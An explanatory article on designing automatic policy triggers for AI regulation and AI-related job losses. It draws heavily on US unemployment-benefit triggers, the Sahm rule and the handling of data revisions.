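# How to design automatic AI policy triggers that withstand data revisions and manipulation

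## What an automatic trigger is and why its number can change later

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts or ends a policy when a named number meets a stated condition, without a new political decision. Governments have long used such rules to lengthen unemployment benefits in recessions and to restrain public debt. More recently, lawmakers and companies have begun writing them for artificial intelligence, using numbers such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Statistical agencies revise the numbers that triggers use and change how they calculate them, and the people a rule affects have reasons to push the numbers up or down.

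The US Extended Benefits program, for example, pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. One of its tests is whether a state's unemployment rate, averaged over three months, has reached 6.5%. Suppose the average is exactly 6.5% and payments begin. Months later, federal statisticians revise the average to 6.4%. By the revised figure, the state did not meet the test, but thousands of people have already received the money.

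The program's regulation, the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), specifies in advance that the decision rests on the first print (the first value published for a period) and that a later revision does not reopen it. An older version, the department's *Determination of "on" and "off" indicators*, gives as a reason for a similar limit on correcting errors in the program's other indicator that recovering money already paid out is not practical. A drafter could choose a different way to handle revisions, but it matters that the rule specifies one.

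### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The right-hand column shows them for the unemployment test just described, as the Department of Labor sets it out.

| Part | What it settles | Extended Benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Which number the rule watches | The state's seasonally adjusted unemployment rate |
| Threshold | The value at which the rule fires | 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the two preceding years |
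| Time window | The period that the number covers | The latest three months with published data for all states |
| Published version | Which vintage (the statistic as it stood on a given date) counts | The initial release |
| Certifying body | Who declares that the condition holds | The Secretary of Labor, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data |
| Consequence | What starts, and when | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits, from the third week after the condition holds |
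| Exit | What ends it | Either half of the threshold test fails, after a minimum of 13 weeks |

The second half of the threshold test is a look-back, which compares the indicator with its level in earlier years. It limits the program to states where conditions are getting worse.

Under indexing, a payment moves continuously with a number, while a trigger changes the payment only when the number crosses a threshold. If a $1,000 monthly pension is indexed to consumer prices and the price index is 0.1% too high, the pension is $1 too high. With a trigger, most errors have no effect because the number is far from the threshold, but an error when the number is close to it can decide the whole payment. In 1993 the length of a federal extension of unemployment benefits depended on the national unemployment rate. The rate had stood at 7% for three months, slipped to 6.9% in May and returned to 7%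 in June, which left the two-month average just under 7%. Because of that small difference, new claimants in most states would get 10 extra weeks of benefits instead of 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dip in Jobless Rate Leads to Cuts in Extended Benefits*.

A rebuttable presumption is a weaker device. Crossing the threshold starts a review, and the party concerned can then argue that the threshold gives the wrong result in its case. The EU's AI Act uses training compute this way. An error in the number does less harm here because someone looks at the case before the full consequence follows, but the review takes time and staff, and it brings back some of the discretion that a trigger removes.

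### Revision, method change and gaming

A revision is a change to a published value as more data arrive, with the method unchanged. For example, the FRED Blog's *Revisions to 2025 state employment* reports that the yearly revision of state employment figures in April 2026 cut the number of states with job growth in 2025 from 34 to 22 out of 50. A rule that sent aid to every state without job growth, using the earlier figures, would have missed at least 12 states that qualified under the revised ones.

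Some indicators are revised more than others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the US national unemployment rate only once a year, when it updates the seasonal adjustment, as the economist Claudia Sahm explains in the notes to her *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. State rates are estimated with statistical models, and the bureau typically revises the latest five years of them near the start of each year, using new population figures and re-estimated models. A trigger based on a state's unemployment rate is therefore more exposed to revision than the same trigger based on the national rate.

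Errors can be larger than ordinary revisions. In November 2021 the bureau corrected Michigan's September rate from 4.6% to 6.3% because of an outlier in its modeling from the previous winter. State officials said they had flagged the problem in May, according to AP's *Michigan Unemployment Is Revised Higher, Above US Rate*. The same round of corrections lowered Indiana's rate from 4.0% to 3.5%, according to AP's *Revision pushes Indiana jobless rate further below US mark* (2021).

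A method change is a change in how an agency defines, collects or calculates an indicator. Even a small, reasonable one can change whether a trigger is met, as the Extended Benefits look-back shows. Until 2011, the Department of Labor divided a state's current unemployment rate by its earlier rate and dropped every digit after the second decimal place. It then began rounding to two decimal places instead. If a state's rate was 6.8%, up from 6.2% a year before, the ratio was 1.0968. The old method turned this into 109%, so the state failed the 110% test on that year's comparison. The new method turned the same ratio into 110%, so the state passed. The statute had never specified the arithmetic, and the department reasonably defended the switch on the grounds that the rates come from a sample and are already rounded.

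Gaming means changing the measured number, or one's position relative to the threshold, without changing what the rule is meant to address. A company games a compute threshold if it stops a training run just below the line and makes up the lost capability in ways that don't count toward the threshold. A government games a debt limit if it moves borrowing into a fund outside the official budget.

These two cases call for different defenses. A firm is subject to a rule that someone else wrote, often based on a number the firm reports itself, so the defenses are broad definitions and inspection. A government may have written the rule, may employ the statisticians, and may be able to choose when the rule applies to it. New Mexico had that last choice in 2021. On March 15, new federal data put the state's three-month average unemployment rate above 8%, the threshold for a longer version of Extended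 Benefits. Two days later the state enacted a law adopting the optional indicator that made the payments possible, according to the Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program*. "Gaming" would be too strong a word, because this was lawful and unemployment in New Mexico really was high, but the state adopted the indicator when the number was already available.

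Money explains much of this behavior. At the start of 2009, only 11 states had adopted the optional indicator. Once the federal government offered to pay the full cost of the benefits, another 28 adopted it, but only for as long as the federal money lasted.

### False alarms and misses

Even an accurate, honestly reported number can set off a trigger when it should not (a false alarm) or fail to set it off when it should (a miss).

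Sahm's own rule has produced at least one false alarm. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months, and Sahm designed it to trigger stimulus payments. It fired in November 1976 with no recession under way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). It also fired on the figures for July 2024. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows that the reading was back below the threshold by October, at 0.43, and had fallen to 0.27 by February 2025, so the 2024 signal looks like a second false alarm.

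Extended Benefits has mostly had the opposite problem of not switching on when unemployment was high. Its original indicator, which counts benefit claims, failed to activate the program in many states during the recession of the early 1990s, so Congress added the unemployment-rate test. Few states adopted the new test at first. Between 2001 and 2004, which the Department of Labor classes as a period of high unemployment, the program was on in 1.4% of state-months.

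Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. People who design recession rules usually aim for no false alarms, and as the research group Employ America points out, that leaves some risk of recession even while the indicator sits below the line. Where the balance should fall depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the number, that the problem is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and waiting costs *pM*, so acting is the cheaper choice whenever

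*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a problem is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule should fire once the problem is 20% likely. If the two are equally harmful, it should wait until the problem is 50% likely.

For a cash benefit, *F* is modest, so the trigger can be sensitive even if it sometimes fires by mistake. The money goes to people who are out of work in any case, and the payments stop within months. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) used later data revisions to identify benefit extensions that happened only because unemployment had been mismeasured, and found that they had little effect on state economies. Its estimates imply that longer benefits raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points during the Great Recession.

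By contrast, a false alarm that halts AI training leaves very expensive chips idle and may help a competitor outside the rule's reach gain ground. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives erode credibility and build pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm accumulate unseen. A miss could allow the release of a dangerous system that nobody can recall. Both errors can do great harm, and informed people disagree about *M*, some by orders of magnitude. The formula still applies, but there is no series of past episodes from which to estimate its values. A drafter who copies a threshold's strictness from benefit law also copies a ratio that is wrong for AI training.

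### The case for automatic action, and the case against

The simplest argument for a trigger is speed. The AI company Anthropic opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by complaining that policymaking "was built for a slower world." In past US recessions, Congress often approved extra benefits case by case, but NELP, a workers' advocacy group, doubts that Congress can be counted on to do so again.

The other argument is that a rule agreed beforehand is harder to negotiate away, since the parties settle it before they know whom it will hit first. Mengesha observes that AI firms resist codified triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, which is some evidence that a codified trigger would bind. Mengesha also cites laboratory games modeled on climate change, in which players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster. When they do not know where the disaster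 threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Applying this result to AI firms is an analogy, but it gives a reason to publish a definite threshold. The legislature that passed a trigger can still repeal it.

The main argument against automatic triggers is that the number may stop tracking the problem. When the Sahm rule fired in 2024, its creator, Claudia Sahm, was among those who doubted the signal. She told Fortune (2024) that "this time really could be different," because immigration and people returning to the workforce were pushing up the unemployment rate while household income and spending held firm. Some 420,000 people had joined the labor force in July alone. The rise in unemployment was real, but it no longer meant what it had in earlier decades.

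The opposite failure did more harm. The older Extended Benefits indicator counts people who claim regular unemployment benefits and leaves out those who have moved on to extended ones. In 2020 it switched the program on across nearly the whole country. As people exhausted their regular benefits, they dropped out of the count and the indicator fell. The program then switched off early in 33 states while long-term unemployment was still elevated, as *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* documents. Claims also failed to reflect a more recent rise in unemployment. Between January 2025 and February 2026 the number of unemployed Americans rose by nearly 700,000, NELP reports, yet the number on state benefits hardly moved over the year.

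These failures are serious, but they are evidence more against particular indicators than against automatic triggers, and case-by-case legislation sometimes fails too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and asks for a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. A trigger without such a provision relies on today's indicator continuing to mean the same thing, which is unlikely in AI.

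The AI triggers in force or under discussion in 2026, some of them still far from having all seven parts, are these:

- compute thresholds in law, among them those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53;
- AI companies' own capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical gates and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels;
- proposals for a shared limit on pretraining loss, a score of how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training stages;
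- responses to job losses in tiers, which Anthropic sets at roughly 5%, 10% and "unprecedented" unemployment;
- support for workers that expands when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds," in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

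## Setting the threshold, the averaging period and the way out

After picking an indicator, a drafter still has to decide how high it must go to trigger the policy, how many weeks or months to average, and what ends the policy. Congress made these choices for Extended Benefits in 1970 and has changed several of them since. One of them, the look-back, failed badly in 2012, and that failure is relevant to anyone writing a trigger for job losses.

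### The Extended Benefits tests

The *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, as amended, lets a state switch the program on in any of three ways. Two use the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular state benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance system covers. The third uses the total unemployment rate, which counts people who are out of work and looking, whether or not they claim benefits.

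| Test | Level | Look-back | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average (all states) | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate, 13-week average (optional) | At least 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, three-month average (optional) | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the past two years | Up to 13 |
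| Higher tier of the total-rate test | At least 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 |

The trouble with the insured rate is that it leaves out many unemployed people. In almost all states a claimant must have lost a job involuntarily and have earned enough in recent quarters. That excludes most people who quit and anyone looking for a first job, and many who qualify never apply. In 2018 only 28% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits, according to *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019). Excluding people who had been out of work too long to qualify, the share ranged from 10.8% in North Carolina to 63.4% in New Jersey.

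Because of those shares, the same 5% threshold represents very different levels of unemployment in different states. An insured rate of 5% requires five claimants for every 100 covered jobs. At the 2018 shares, it takes about eight unemployed people to produce five claimants in New Jersey and about 46 in North Carolina. The gap narrows somewhat in a recession because laid-off workers with long work histories are more likely to qualify, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* explains. Even so, almost every state that triggered extended benefits between 2008 and 2013 did so through the total rate.

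States without that option could have severe unemployment and still not receive Extended Benefits. In the autumn of 2011 Mississippi's unemployment rate was 10.4%, but its insured rate was 3.06%. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) shows that the state's last period of Extended Benefits ended in July 1983.

This matters for AI because some early evidence concerns people starting their careers. Anthropic (2026) cites findings that employment growth has been weaker for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. People who have never been hired cannot claim unemployment insurance, so a trigger based on the insured rate would miss that kind of harm almost entirely.

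### How a look-back fails

One legitimate purpose of a look-back is to correct for the seasons. Unemployment claims rise and fall with the time of year, and comparing a period with the same weeks of earlier years removes most of that pattern. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that the insured-rate look-back arose mainly because seasonally adjusting every state's weekly claims was costly and difficult.

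The other purpose is to keep a recession program from becoming permanent where unemployment is always high. Puerto Rico's rate was 15.5% in the summer of 2011. According to the trigger notice, that was 134% of the rate three years earlier, which implies a rate of about 11.6% in 2008. Puerto Rico would therefore have met a 6.5% threshold alone well before the worst of the recession.

The drawback is that the test measures deterioration, and unemployment can stop rising and remain high. Suppose a state's rate rises from 5% to 9% and then stays near 9%. The total-rate test requires the current rate to be at least 1.1 times the lowest of the rates in the look-back years.

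| Year | Unemployment rate | Two-year look-back | Three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | Off | Off |
| 2 | 9.0% | On (180% of year 1) | On (180% of year 1) |
| 3 | 9.2% | On (184% of year 1) | On (184% of year 1) |
| 4 | 9.1% | Off (at best 101%, against year 2) | On (182% of year 1) |
| 5 | 9.0% | Off (at best 99%, against year 4) | Off (at best 100%, against year 2) |

In year 4 the two-year test fails because the last good year has dropped out of the comparison. A three-year test passes, but only until year 5. Under the two-year test, a state that had reached 9% would need about 9.9% within two years and about 10.9% two years after that to stay on.

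Congress anticipated this, and a law signed in December 2010 temporarily let states compare their unemployment rate with the rates of the previous three years instead of two. Later amendments extended the option through the end of 2013. Thirty-three states adopted it for the total unemployment rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2012). At the start of October 2011, the program was on in 33 states and the District of Columbia, and by the ratios in the trigger notice, 32 of those 34 qualified only through the third-year comparison. Nevada had the highest unemployment rate of any state, 12.9%, which was 87% of its rate a year earlier, 99% of its rate two years earlier and 193% of its rate three years earlier.

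Arizona and Alaska had kept the two-year version, and their benefits ended in June 2011. Arizona's rate was still 9.3% that summer and would have easily passed a three-year test. Elsewhere, NELP reported, legislators under pressure from business groups used the look-back bills to pass permanent cuts to their states' regular unemployment insurance. A fix that needs separate approval from every state gives opponents of the benefits a chance to bargain like this.

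Then the third year stopped helping too. In December 2011 NELP's George Wentworth told the Christian Science Monitor that states would need a four-year look-back to get the same effect, but Congress did not provide one. From the start of 2012 to May, benefits ended in 25 high-unemployment states and more than 400,000 people lost them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. California's case is the hardest to defend, because Bell and colleagues report that the program switched on there in March 2009, with unemployment at 9.7%, and switched off in May 2012, with unemployment at 10.9%.

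The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities later raised its count to 511,000 people, with Idaho the only state still paying. By the week of August 12, no state qualified. Some of the decline in 2012 reflected real recovery, and a few states, though not California, would soon have lost their benefits on the level test.

The problem is worse when job losses are permanent. If AI eliminates a large block of jobs for good, unemployment might rise once and stay up. Any trigger that compares current unemployment with a moving window of recent years will then switch off after a fixed time, and lengthening the window only delays this. A trigger based on layoffs has a similar defect, because layoffs can return to normal as soon as the cuts end, even if the people who lost their jobs haven't found new ones. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) proposes a trigger of this kind, with support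 that expands automatically "when layoffs spike," but gives no thresholds.

A look-back also depends on two numbers, so a revision to either can change the result. Six states failed the 110% test in spring 2012 because of new unemployment figures and revisions to the earlier years, according to the Department of Labor (2012).

### The Sahm rule and a fixed starting point

The Sahm rule tests only for a change in the unemployment rate, and Claudia Sahm found a better way to end the policy. When the rule was triggered in July 2024, the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13%, up 0.53 points from its 12-month low of 3.6%, and the threshold was 0.5 points.

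A test of change has an advantage over a fixed threshold when switching a policy on, because the normal level of unemployment drifts over the decades. A threshold that suits one recession can be too high for the next. In the 2001 downturn, national unemployment peaked at 6.3%, so a national trigger set at 6.5% would never have fired. The Sahm rule, which tests for change, fired two months after that recession began.

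Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed using the rule to send money to every adult, with a half share for each dependent child. The first year's payments would total 0.7% of GDP. If unemployment then rose by at least two points, a second round of the same size would follow, and later rounds would shrink as unemployment came down. Her formula for the later rounds, as a share of the first year's amount, is

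(current rate − starting rate − 2) / (peak rate − starting rate − 2).

If unemployment starts at 5%, peaks at 10% and is now 9%, the payment is two-thirds of the original. Payments stop once unemployment falls to within two points of its starting rate.

Most importantly, the starting rate stays fixed. In the five-year example above, year 4's payment would be (9.1 − 5 − 2) / (9.2 − 5 − 2), or 95% of the first year's amount, in the same year that the two-year look-back cuts everyone off. The Sahm rule's reading would be close to zero by then, because it compares unemployment only with the past 12 months, but that reading doesn't determine when the payments end. Starting a policy based on the change in unemployment and ending it based on the distance from a fixed base avoids the failure of 2012.

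Sahm's chapter leaves one ambiguity that a statute would have to resolve. Its summary measures the two points from unemployment at the time of the first payment, but its worked example measures them from the rate before the recession. The two bases differ by about half a point, because the rule triggers only after unemployment has risen by that much. With a base of 5.5% instead of 5%, the payment in her example would be 60% of the original instead of 67%.

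With a fixed base, the policy must also provide for unemployment that never comes back down, a problem that a moving base would hide. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for temporary support, from an enduring restructuring, which calls for something permanent. No formula can distinguish them in the first year or two. A sensible clause would continue payments while unemployment stays high and require the legislature to decide by a set date whether to make the program permanent. If the legislature does nothing, the payments should continue, because otherwise the date becomes another arbitrary cutoff.

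The rule has a strong record as a signal, but over a small sample. The Congressional Research Service found that it fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It also fired shortly before the recession began twice, in 1959 and 1969. The Service warns that the half-point threshold is a pattern that happened to hold, and that no theory explains why it should be the right number.

The Sahm rule did not hold in 2024. The immigration and returning workers that Sahm cited explain only part of that year's rise in unemployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, almost two-thirds of the increase over the previous year came from people who had lost jobs, although layoffs remained low. FRED data show that the reading had fallen to 0.07 by June 2026. Had Sahm's proposal been law, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion in the summer of 2024 in response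 to a false alarm. No second round would have followed, because unemployment did not rise by another two points.

Sahm also offers a more cautious version, in which the trigger starts a vote in Congress on a payment whose size and delivery are already settled. This version would probably have prevented the 2024 payment, but it would make payments somewhat slower and less certain in a real recession.

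### How many months to average

Averaging filters out odd readings but delays the response to real changes. Suppose a state's monthly rate has been steady at 5% and the threshold is 6.5%. If the rate jumps to 8% and stays there, a one-month test fires at once, a three-month average crosses the threshold in the second month, and a 12-month average reaches it in the sixth. If the 8% was a fluke and the rate returns to 5% the next month, the one-month test has fired by mistake, while the three-month average peaks at 6% and the 12-month average at 5.25%.

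If monthly errors were independent, averaging *n* months would divide the typical error by the square root of *n*. Three months would cut it by about 42% and 12 months by about 71%. The improvement in unemployment data is smaller because the survey includes many of the same households from month to month. After the first few months, lengthening the window mostly adds delay.

Three months is therefore a reasonable choice for unemployment, and both Sahm and the total-rate test use it. The window should also suit the indicator. Unemployment figures come out early in the following month, but output figures arrive later, and Sahm reckons that a trigger using them would have to wait for two or three weak quarters before signalling a recession.

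A trigger can use different averaging periods for starting and stopping. In the example, when the rate drops from 8% back to 5%, the three-month average falls below the threshold in the second month and the 12-month average in the seventh. For a benefit, where stopping too soon does more harm than stopping late, a drafter could use a three-month average to start payments and a six- or 12-month average to end them.

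### Dead bands and minimum periods

A number hovering around a threshold can switch a policy on and off repeatedly. Engineers usually prevent this with a dead band, a gap between the value that switches something on and the value that switches it off. A thermostat has one so that the furnace does not restart every minute.

Extended Benefits uses minimum periods instead of a dead band. The program turns on and off at the same 6.5% threshold, but after each switch it stays on or off for at least 13 weeks. The table compares the two approaches on an invented series, leaving out the look-back and the short delay before a change takes effect.

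| Month | Three-month average | 6.5% both ways | 6.5% both ways, 13-week minimums | On at 6.5%, off below 6.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | 6.5% | On | On | On |
| 3 | 6.4% | Off | On | On |
| 4 | 6.6% | On | On | On |
| 5 | 6.4% | Off | Off | On |
| 6 | 6.5% | On | Off | On |
| 7 | 6.3% | Off | Off | On |
| 8 | 6.1% | Off | Off | On |
| 9 | 5.9% | Off | Off | Off |

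The bare threshold changes the policy six times in nine months, which is too often for any benefits office to administer. Minimum periods cut this to two changes, but only because the rate has no effect while they run. In month 6, the state meets the test again but gets nothing because the policy switched off the month before. It would have had to wait even if a large employer had closed and the rate had jumped to 8%.

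The dead band also produces two changes, and it responds to the number throughout. It adds about three months of payments at rates that would not have started the program. The band has to be wider than the number's usual errors, since a gap of 0.1 points does little if revisions of 0.2 are common. If a rule restricts something instead of paying for it, the same gap prolongs the restriction, and the drafter should be sure that a restriction that lasts too long is better than one that ends too early.

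A dead band on the unemployment level would not have kept the program running in California in 2012. The state's unemployment rate was more than four points above the threshold, and the program ended because the state failed the look-back test.

### One cliff or several steps

A claimant who has used up regular benefits gets no extra weeks from the total-rate test when unemployment is 6.4%, but can get 13 when it is 6.5%. The average weekly benefit in 2018 was $359, so a tenth of a point could be worth about $4,700 to each claimant. A jump that large makes small errors near the threshold costly and gives everyone involved a reason to dispute the measured rate.

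A gradual schedule makes small changes in the reported unemployment rate matter less. If the extra weeks rose evenly from zero at 6% unemployment to 20 at 8%, each tenth of a point would add one week. Sahm's formula for later payments is gradual in this way as unemployment falls. Steps are a compromise between a single cutoff and a gradual schedule, and they are easier to explain to claimants and to program. Ease of programming matters because, as Anthropic notes, many states run unemployment insurance on old systems that took months to handle the pandemic extensions.

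Responding in steps also helps when nobody yet knows how bad things will get. Sahm points out that the early rise in unemployment looked similar in 2001 and 2008, but unemployment then rose more than twice as much the second time. A moderate first response, with larger ones held in reserve, suits that uncertainty better than a single response sized for an average recession.

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese would add two steps to Extended Benefits. Regular and extended benefits together would last 60 weeks when unemployment passed 9%, and 73 weeks at 10%. They see little economic reason to go further, because few people stay unemployed that long even in severe recessions, and Congress would have had more than two years to act by then.

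### Reform proposals and local slumps

To deal with the failures described above, they would also drop the look-backs and have the federal government pay the full cost of the program, since states that must pay half seldom adopt the total-rate test. In their simulation of a recession like that of 2008–09, removing the look-backs adds $7.7 billion a year to spending. In a mild recession it adds nothing, because unemployment falls before the look-backs can bind. The figures assume that everyone eligible claims, so actual costs would be lower.

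Dropping the look-backs would leave places like Puerto Rico on extended benefits more or less permanently. With full federal funding, the rest of the country would pay for them. Some would call this a flaw and others a fair response to chronic unemployment. A drafter who wants to avoid it without keeping the present rule could compare unemployment with a fixed base from before the downturn, as Sahm does.

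The two economists also concede that longer benefits do little to stimulate the economy early in a recession, when few people have been out of work long enough to need them. They would therefore raise weekly benefits by $50 for all recipients in a state as soon as the state's trigger is met.

All of these triggers still work state by state, whereas Sahm's uses one national number. A national trigger ignores local slumps. In the October 2011 notice, unemployment ranged from 3.3% in North Dakota to 12.9% in Nevada. A national rule would have treated both states the same, and in a good year for the country it would do nothing for a state whose main industry had collapsed. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese add that benefit extensions direct federal money to the communities losing the most jobs, where its effect on the economy is probably larger than average.

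State figures, however, are noisier and more heavily revised than national ones, and a broad recession calls for a fast response everywhere. A national number suits Sahm's payments because they are meant to support national demand, while a state number is better for Extended Benefits, which is meant to help people where work is scarce. A program with both aims could start when either number crosses its threshold.

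Anthropic's proposal leaves this choice unclear. It says that the Extended Benefits triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests making extension "automatic and uniform across states." That could mean one mandatory rule applied to each state's own unemployment, which would still respond to local slumps and would have covered Mississippi in 2011, or it could mean the same number of weeks everywhere at the same time, which would again treat North Dakota and Nevada the same.

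## Choosing which published version of a number counts

A state's unemployment rate for a single month can have several published values, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates for recent years each winter. If a rule specifies the rate but not the version, people can dispute whether the trigger was met whenever those values fall on different sides of the threshold. Anthropic's framework for AI job losses uses the unemployment rate as its primary trigger but doesn't specify which version counts.

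A drafter has four options. To compare them, suppose the threshold for a benefit is 6.5%, the first published figure is 6.6%, and a revision a year later lowers that figure to 6.4%.

| Option | Result in the example | Who bears the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First print is final | Payments start and stand | The government, which pays for a benefit that the revised figure would not support | None after publication |
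| Wait for a later vintage | Payments never start | Nobody here, but in a real downturn the unemployed get no help during the wait | Months, sometimes more than a year |
| Act on the first print and true up | Payments start, and the government later tries to recover them | Recipients, who may owe money they have already spent | None, but the final amount stays open |
| Demand a margin, such as a reading of 6.8% | Payments do not start | Nobody here, but people go without wherever the true rate is between 6.5% and 6.8% | None in a sharp rise, possibly months in a slow one |

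Under the first option, if the first published figure is too low rather than too high, claimants bear the loss instead of the government because they never receive the benefit.

### Treating the first print as final

A rule can get a final number in two ways. Either the agency does not revise the number, or the rule ignores the revisions.

US consumer prices are the main example of a number that the issuing agency does not revise. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff collect almost all the prices themselves, and nearly all of them arrive in time for the month's calculation, so there are few late reports to add. Revisions would also be costly for users, according to the bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2023), because pensions, tax brackets and private contracts depend on the index. The bureau therefore treats its two main unadjusted indexes as final when issued and changes them only to correct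 a rare error.

Social Security relies on this. Its annual cost-of-living adjustment compares the July–September average of one of those indexes, the CPI-W, with the average for the same months of the last year that had an adjustment. The agency rounds the increase to the nearest tenth of a percent, as the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* explains. For the 2026 adjustment, the averages were 317.265 and 308.729, according to Money. That is a rise of 2.765%, which rounds to 2.8%.

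The rounding also creates a small threshold. If the 2025 average had been 0.05 index points lower, the adjustment would have been 2.7%. For a retiree receiving $2,000 a month, the difference is $2, so almost nobody has a reason to dispute it.

Using a final figure also makes the adjustment fast. On October 14, 2026, two weeks after the quarter ended, the Social Security Administration announced a 3.6% increase for 76 million people, most of whom will receive it from January (*Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027*, 2026). The adjustment could not happen that quickly if the law required final figures from the bureau's chained price index, which accounts for shoppers switching between goods as prices change. That index depends on spending data that arrive late, so the bureau revises it three times and finalizes it 10 to 12 months after first publication. The September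 2026 value will not be final until the second half of 2027.

An index that is never revised can still be wrong, since it comes from a sample of prices. But the parties can settle the payment without having to adjust it later.

Even for consumer prices, a drafter has to name the right series. Crawford and Stewart's *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes thousands of price indexes every month, and that many contracts refer only to "the Consumer Price Index." The bureau recalculates its seasonally adjusted indexes for up to five years, so its *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* calls them inappropriate for contracts.

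The unemployment test for Extended Benefits has this problem because it uses a seasonally adjusted rate. Its first-print rule solves the problem in the second way.

### What a data error did to benefits in 2013

Ignoring revisions will give some people the wrong benefit. The data errors that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues studied show how far off that benefit can be.

For example, in April 2013 a federal emergency program paid 14 extra weeks of unemployment benefits in every state, and 14 more in states where the three-month average unemployment rate was at least 6%. The figures available at the time put Louisiana just under 6% and Wisconsin just under 7%, so unemployed people could get 14 extra weeks in Louisiana and 28 in Wisconsin. Revised figures later put Louisiana just under 7% as well. The two states had about the same unemployment rate, and the whole difference in benefits came from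 an error in the data.

Economists had long struggled to measure what longer benefits do to unemployment, because high unemployment lengthens benefits by law. A simple comparison of states with long and short benefits would find more unemployment where benefits are longer, even if the benefits had no effect at all. The study gets around this by splitting the weeks of benefits in each state and month into two parts:

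actual weeks = weeks that the revised data would have given + error.

In April 2013, the error was −14 weeks for Louisiana and zero for Wisconsin. The first part reflects real economic conditions, while the error reflects only mismeasurement, so the error works somewhat like a random assignment of longer or shorter benefits. The researchers then compared how unemployment changed after errors of different sizes.

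The effect was very small. The upper limit of 0.3 percentage points given earlier is for the increase in the maximum duration of benefits from 26 to 99 weeks during the Great Recession, or about 0.02 points for each extra month.

That estimate warrants some caution. An error lasts only until the figures change, and workers and employers may respond less to a brief, accidental change in benefits than to an extension they expect to continue. The revised data are also estimates, and if they are wrong too, part of what the study counts as error reflected real conditions. Neither point changes the lesson for triggers, which is that a data error alone moved benefits by 14 weeks.

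The result also supports acting on the first published figure when the consequence is a cash benefit. Mistakenly short benefits were harder on individuals. Someone in Louisiana who ran out of benefits that spring had to look for work with half the extra help available in Wisconsin, where the labor market was about as weak.

### Waiting for a later vintage

The US count of payroll jobs shows what a drafter gains and loses by waiting for the revised figure. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of jobs from a survey of employers. Once a year it replaces the March estimate with a nearly complete count, about 97% of which comes from employers' unemployment insurance tax records. The change is called the benchmark revision.

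| March of | Benchmark revision (jobs) | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +506,000 | +0.3% |
| 2023 | −187,000 | −0.1% |
| 2024 | −598,000 | −0.4% |
| 2025 | −862,000 | −0.5% |
| 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −0.1% |

The first three rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). The 2025 figure comes from the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026); revisions over the previous 10 years averaged 0.2%, ignoring whether they were up or down. Revisions have been unusually large since the pandemic because of difficulties with the bureau's models and low survey response rates, according to the news site of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

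The estimated size of a revision can itself be revised. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put the revision to March 2025 employment at −911,000 jobs. The final revision, published five months later, was 49,000 jobs smaller.

A half-percent revision usually matters little for a trigger based on the total number of jobs, but it can be decisive for one based on job growth. Growth is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can overwhelm it. Along with the benchmark, the bureau cut its figure for jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters reported. If a law had promised aid to workers when the economy added fewer than 300,000 jobs in a year, workers would have qualified under the later figure but not the earlier one.

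The wait for better data is long. The final benchmark for March 2026 is due in February 2027, 11 months later. The wait can be longer for other months. April 2025 fell just after a benchmark month, so its figure will not be settled against tax records until the next benchmark is published in February 2027, 22 months later. A worker who lost a job that April would have used up 26 weeks of regular benefits before the end of 2025.

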